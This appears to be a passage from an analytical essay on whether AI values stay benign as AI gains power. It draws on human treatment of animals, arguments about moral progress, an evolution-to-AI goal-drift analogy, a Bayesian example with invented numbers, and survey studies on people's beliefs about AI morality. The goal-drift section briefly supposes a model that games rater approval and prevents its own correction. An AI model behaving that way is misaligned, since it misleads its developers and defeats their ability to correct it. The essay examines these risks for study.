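McCluskey suggests looking at how people treat cats and chickens, whose minds are very different from ours. His impression is that rising human intelligence has not improved this treatment, while rising wealth has improved it slightly. Most people know at least roughly what happens on factory farms, but price seems to influence what they buy more than ethical insight does. People also protect some animals partly to show others that they are cooperative. Caring for a dog does this better than caring for an octopus, because dogs can show gratitude and neighbours are more likely to notice. McCluskey sees no obvious reason why superintelligent machines would want to impress each other by caring for humans.

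Even an AI system that cared about people might look after them badly. McCluskey gives the example of parents, who have increasingly restricted their children's freedom to wander during his lifetime. He compares these children to zoo animals, safer but less happy, and can easily imagine AI systems treating adults the same way.

McCluskey finds these moral trends only weakly reassuring. He thinks uncertainty about them should bring a sensible person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe below 90 percent, but that getting it to 50 percent or less would require examining what goals training is likely to give AI systems. A commenter on his post thought the trend offers no reassurance, because AI systems would lack the evolutionary history that humans share with other animals. That seems too pessimistic about systems that learn from human writing, though the commenter is right to warn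 that they may be very different from us.

### Why moral progress might stop

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether powerful people would eventually agree on what is good and act on it. They report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected this even of a global dictator, given the right conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it, because someone may want to help the poor without wanting to do whatever turns out to be best. Such a person would not change course on learning that something else mattered more, so better moral knowledge alone might not improve their conduct.

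MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several explanations of past progress that give no reason to expect it to continue. Liberal values may have spread because particular countries industrialized first and won particular wars. They may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once human labour loses its value. Or countries and groups may have adopted them under pressure from others. The Mormon church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Like McCluskey, they also point out that people judge past values by present ones.

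Even if something real has driven moral progress, it could stop working. Workers, women and minorities gained better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them every day. Engineers might design digital minds that never complain, or that enjoy a kind of servitude that is still wrong. People who might never exist cannot object to decisions about whether to create them.

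Groups did not always have to speak up for themselves, since young children gained legal protection without organising. But protest by the affected group often helped, even where others led the campaign. British petitioners had worked for emancipation for years when a large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 made the matter urgent. Unlike chickens, humans could tell powerful AI systems what they wanted, but this would matter only if the systems cared about humans or still needed them.

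MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that greater power could increase moral disagreement. Today, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing malaria. With far better technology, the first might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, while the second might see little value in such lives. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People may therefore agree now because they have little power to pursue exactly what they value.

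MacAskill now expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve about 5 to 10 percent of the value of the best possible future. A world that fell that far short could still be much better than the present one, so his estimate is compatible with much of Sumner's optimism.

### The same history as goal drift

Much of what we call moral progress looks like a failure of control if we treat evolution, the process that shaped us, as though it had a goal. Natural selection favoured brains that led people to leave more descendants. For most of human history, sexual desire and love of children did this fairly reliably. Then people became richer, gained effective contraception and chose to have smaller families. By the late nineteenth century, American women were having fewer than four children each, on average. Forethought calculates that if the number had never fallen below four, the United States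 would now have more than a billion people.

Concern for strangers on other continents, like having a smaller family, does little for anyone's genes. It probably grew out of feelings that had helped people look after relatives and keep allies in small groups. On this reading, both the wider moral circle and the smaller family are cases of goal drift, in which a mind gains power and uses it for ends that its training did not select for. In this comparison, AI developers correspond to evolution and AI systems to humans.

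An optimist can reply that human nature has been quite stable. Although people have gained enormous powers, they still love their children, and most are still kind to those around them. Evolution gave them a way of learning that regularly produces kindness. Engineers might study how children develop kindness and try to reproduce it in AI systems, without copying the evolutionary pressures that led to it.

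But stable values can have very different results when circumstances change. Contraception separated sex from having children, so birth rates could fall without sexual desire weakening. Similarly, a model that learned to value its raters' approval could keep that value and, with more power, get approval in ways its developers would hate. Developers have one large advantage over natural selection, since they can test a model and correct it before releasing it. This advantage lasts only while they can notice the problem and the model cannot prevent the correction.

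Drift need not be bad for everyone. Humans like the direction they drifted in, and Sumner hopes an unaligned AI would also drift in a direction that is good for humans. But the comparison with evolution gives no reason to expect that direction.

### How much the human record should change our minds

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence is when two explanations both fit it. Let B be the hypothesis that learned values stay benign as their holder gains power. Let N be the hypothesis that they do so only among agents who need each other. Somebody starts by giving each a probability of 50 percent. The human record R, including its atrocities, is 80 percent likely if B is true and 60 percent likely if N is true. Bayes' theorem then gives

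P(B | R) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57.

Belief in B rises from 50 to 57 percent. The increase is small because most people in the record lived among others who could resist them or whose help they needed, so N predicts much of the same history. Starting from 50 percent, the result depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, so it would also be 57 percent if the record were 8 percent likely under B and 6 percent likely under N.

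To widen the gap, we would need evidence that is likely under B but unlikely under N. The best evidence would be cases in which the strong treated the weak well for a long time without needing or fearing them. A consistent record of such cases might be 60 percent likely under B and 20 percent likely under N. Factory farming favors N, with a likelihood of 30 percent under B and 60 percent under N in the next table. Each added piece of evidence must be separate from the original record, or we would be counting the same evidence twice.

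| Evidence or assumption | Belief in B before | Belief in B after |
|---|---|---|
| Human record alone | 50% | 57% |
| Then a consistent record of kindness to the powerless | 57% | 80% |
| Or instead, factory farming | 57% | 40% |
| Human record alone, with a third hypothesis | 33% | 36% |

The last row adds Soares and Yudkowsky's view that kindness depends on peculiarities of human brains. The human record is also 80 percent likely under this hypothesis, so it does not favor either this hypothesis or B over the other. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the record raises the probability of B by only three percentage points.

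Humanity is also a small sample. Suppose ten unrelated species had each become powerful and left a record like ours. If the records were independent, each would multiply the odds of B against N by 4/3, and belief in B would rise from 50 to about 95 percent. Ten countries provide much less evidence than ten species would, because their people have the same kind of brain and copy each other's laws, and sometimes one government forces its laws on another. Millions of court records can settle whether homicide fell in Europe, but they all concern one species. Observing many AI systems with different training would provide a more relevant sample.

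### What people assume about intelligent machines

Many people already expect smarter machines to be more moral. Myers and Everett tested this in nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants, mostly in Britain. In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. They were told that experts had rated this agent very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was human or artificial.

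"More moral" could mean better at understanding moral rules, which is reasonable to expect of an intelligent machine. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, such as predicting which actions will have bad outcomes, from moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm and help others. They also defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. In one of these studies, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI on seven-point scales, read about a breakthrough that greatly increased the agent's intelligence, and then rated the agent again.

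| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The increase in moral motivation was about twice as large for the machine as for the man. In another study, 365 people said directly how much they expected a breakthrough in intelligence to change each trait. They again expected moral motivation to rise, but by about the same amount for both agents.

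The results on danger were less consistent. In the last study, people expected greater intelligence to make both agents more dangerous but also more trustworthy. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence makes people worry about what an agent can do but think better of its intentions. If so, assuming good intentions could lead people to underestimate the risk.

These studies probably overstate how firmly people hold the assumption. Participants knew very little about OmegaAI, so they had little except its intelligence to go on when guessing its morals. In three of the five studies with a breakthrough, the agent started with very low intelligence. A very stupid machine may not seem capable of caring about anything, so people could expect some improvement without thinking that a superhuman machine would be kinder than one of human intelligence. That cannot explain the other two studies, in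 which the AI started out comparable to current models and people still expected greater intelligence to make it more moral. Participants may also have assumed that a company able to build a brilliant machine would take care to make it safe. Myers and Everett doubt this, because people made a similar inference about Tom and because the breakthrough concerned only intelligence.

The studies cannot show whether the assumption is true. At present the assumption may often lead people to the right answer about a model, because developers give their most capable models extensive safety training. Myers and Everett worry that people who credit intelligence for the result will see less need to pay for that training.
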